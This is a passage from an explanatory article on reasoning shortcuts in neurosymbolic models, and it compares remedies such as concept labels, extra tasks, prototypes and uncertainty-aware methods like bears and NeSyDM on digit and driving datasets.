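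Training on the emergency rule as a second task has the same effect as marking the pedestrians, because the right answer in an emergency depends only on whether there is a pedestrian. With the four readings that remain, the car and the ambulance always act correctly, but their explanations can still mention a red light that is not there.

Labelling all 21 concepts in each of BDD-OIA's 16,082 training photographs takes 337,722 judgements. In the 2023 study, adding concept labels raised DeepProbLog's concept score from 39.4 to 60.5, but its action score fell from 71.4 to 68.2. In the worst case, a flexible network could learn the labelled combinations of concepts and misidentify concepts in the others. The number of combinations doubles with each additional yes-or-no concept.

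Labelling only some concepts may not help. In the task with even and odd pairs, labelling the 4s and 9s left DeepProbLog's digit score at 0.1, as did a penalty that pushed the network to use all ten digits about equally often. Combining the two raised the score to 88.0, but with the semantic loss the same combination gave a score of only 41.5.

Training on additional tasks can work very well. In the 2023 study, the three systems had digit scores of zero when trained on sums alone, between 37.6 and 78.1 when trained on products alone, and between 98.3 and 99.8 when trained on both. But each new task needs its own labels, and it is easy to choose one that does not help enough.

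Suppose a system must read the digits in 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, and also say whether the first digit in each sum is larger than the second. It can read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 4 and 2 as 1 and still give every answer correctly. Asking for the product instead of the comparison, as the 2026 overview recommends, still allows a wrong reading, because a network that swaps 4 with 5 and 2 with 3 gets the same sums and products. The overview is therefore not quite right to state that only the intended reading remains. A developer should count the remaining readings instead of trusting that a second task will remove the wrong ones.

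### Separating the parts of the network

Processing each object separately needs no concept labels, and it removed every shortcut in the two tasks with complete training data. But it requires separating the objects, which is easy when each digit has its own image. In a street scene, somebody has to draw a box around each object, or another network has to find them, and that network makes mistakes too. Even with the objects separated, shortcuts remain when the training data have gaps or when the rule is symmetrical, as with the two bits.

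Another remedy that needs no labels is to train the network to rebuild the image from its concepts. A network that labels both 2 and 5 as "4" cannot rebuild both correctly from that label, so this training discourages it from merging them. However, a network that consistently swaps two digits can still rebuild both correctly. On its own, this method did not improve the digit scores in the 2023 study, and rebuilding a whole street scene is much harder than rebuilding a digit.

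### Prototypes

Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, try to get more out of a few labelled examples. Their network turns each image into a list of numbers, and the average list for the labelled examples of a concept becomes its prototype. The closer a new image is to a prototype, the more probable that concept becomes:

*p*(*c*) = exp(−*d*(*c*)²) / Σ exp(−*d*(*k*)²)

Here *d*(*c*) is the distance to the prototype of concept *c*, and the sum runs over all the competing concepts *k*. If there are two concepts, with squared distances of 1 and 3, the first gets a probability of 0.37 / (0.37 + 0.05) ≈ 0.88. During training, the rules still push the network towards right answers, but the prototypes that an unlabelled image resembles also influence which concept the network assigns to it.

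With one labelled image per digit, prototypes raised DeepProbLog's digit score from 4 to 96 in the task with even and odd pairs. An ordinary network pretrained on the same images and more than 150 altered copies reached 55. In a task with coloured shapes, prototypes raised the score from 25 to 94. That score fell to 65 when one concept had no labelled example and to 42 when two had none.

The results on real driving photographs were much weaker. Andolfi and Giunchiglia labelled all 21 concepts in 126 photographs from BDD-OIA, and the concept score rose from 8 to 16. They present this as a significant improvement, but the standard deviations were 13 and 15 points, so the difference may be partly due to chance. A system with a score of 16 also still gets most of its concepts wrong. The starting score of 8 was far below the 39.4 that DeepProbLog had reached in the 2023 study, which suggests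 that the two set-ups differ too much for a direct comparison.

The network showed a clearer improvement in the variety of concept combinations it used. The share of combinations it never used fell from 82 to 35 percent. It therefore merged fewer concepts, but it may still have labeled them incorrectly.

The method assumes that images of the same concept form a distinct cluster in the numbers the network computes for them. Handwritten 3s look fairly similar, but "obstacle" can mean a parked van or a fallen branch, and one photograph can contain several concepts. A small set of examples may therefore not represent such concepts well.

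### Systems that report doubt

If no practical remedy removes the shortcuts, a system can at least warn users about the concepts those shortcuts affect. Most systems do not do this by default, and they are often very confident about concepts they have learned wrongly.

The 2026 overview describes a method called bears, which trains several networks on the same task and encourages them to learn different concepts. One network might output "pedestrian" for an image of a lone pedestrian, while another outputs "red light". Either concept leads to the right answer, so the combined system still stops. But its average probability for each concept is 0.5, which is a warning not to trust either. If all the networks output "green light", that concept keeps a high probability.

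A single network often can't represent this kind of uncertainty, because many systems treat the concepts as independent to simplify the calculations. If such a network gives "pedestrian" and "red light" a probability of 0.5 each, the reasoner calculates a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 that neither is there. The probability that the car should stop is then only 0.75, although every reading that fits the training data requires it to stop. Training penalises this lower probability and so pushes the network towards a single reading, whether or not it is the right one.

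A newer method, NeSyDM, uses one network that fills in the concepts step by step, so each can depend on those already filled in. It matched or improved on bears in tests of how well a method's confidence reflects its accuracy. Developers also do not have to decide how many networks to train. Both methods need more computing power than a standard system.

A system can also ask a person to label the concepts it is least sure about. With bears, this approach needed fewer labels than ordinary methods for choosing examples. But agreement between the networks does not prove that a concept is right. If they all learn to label a pedestrian as a red light, the system will report a red light with high confidence.
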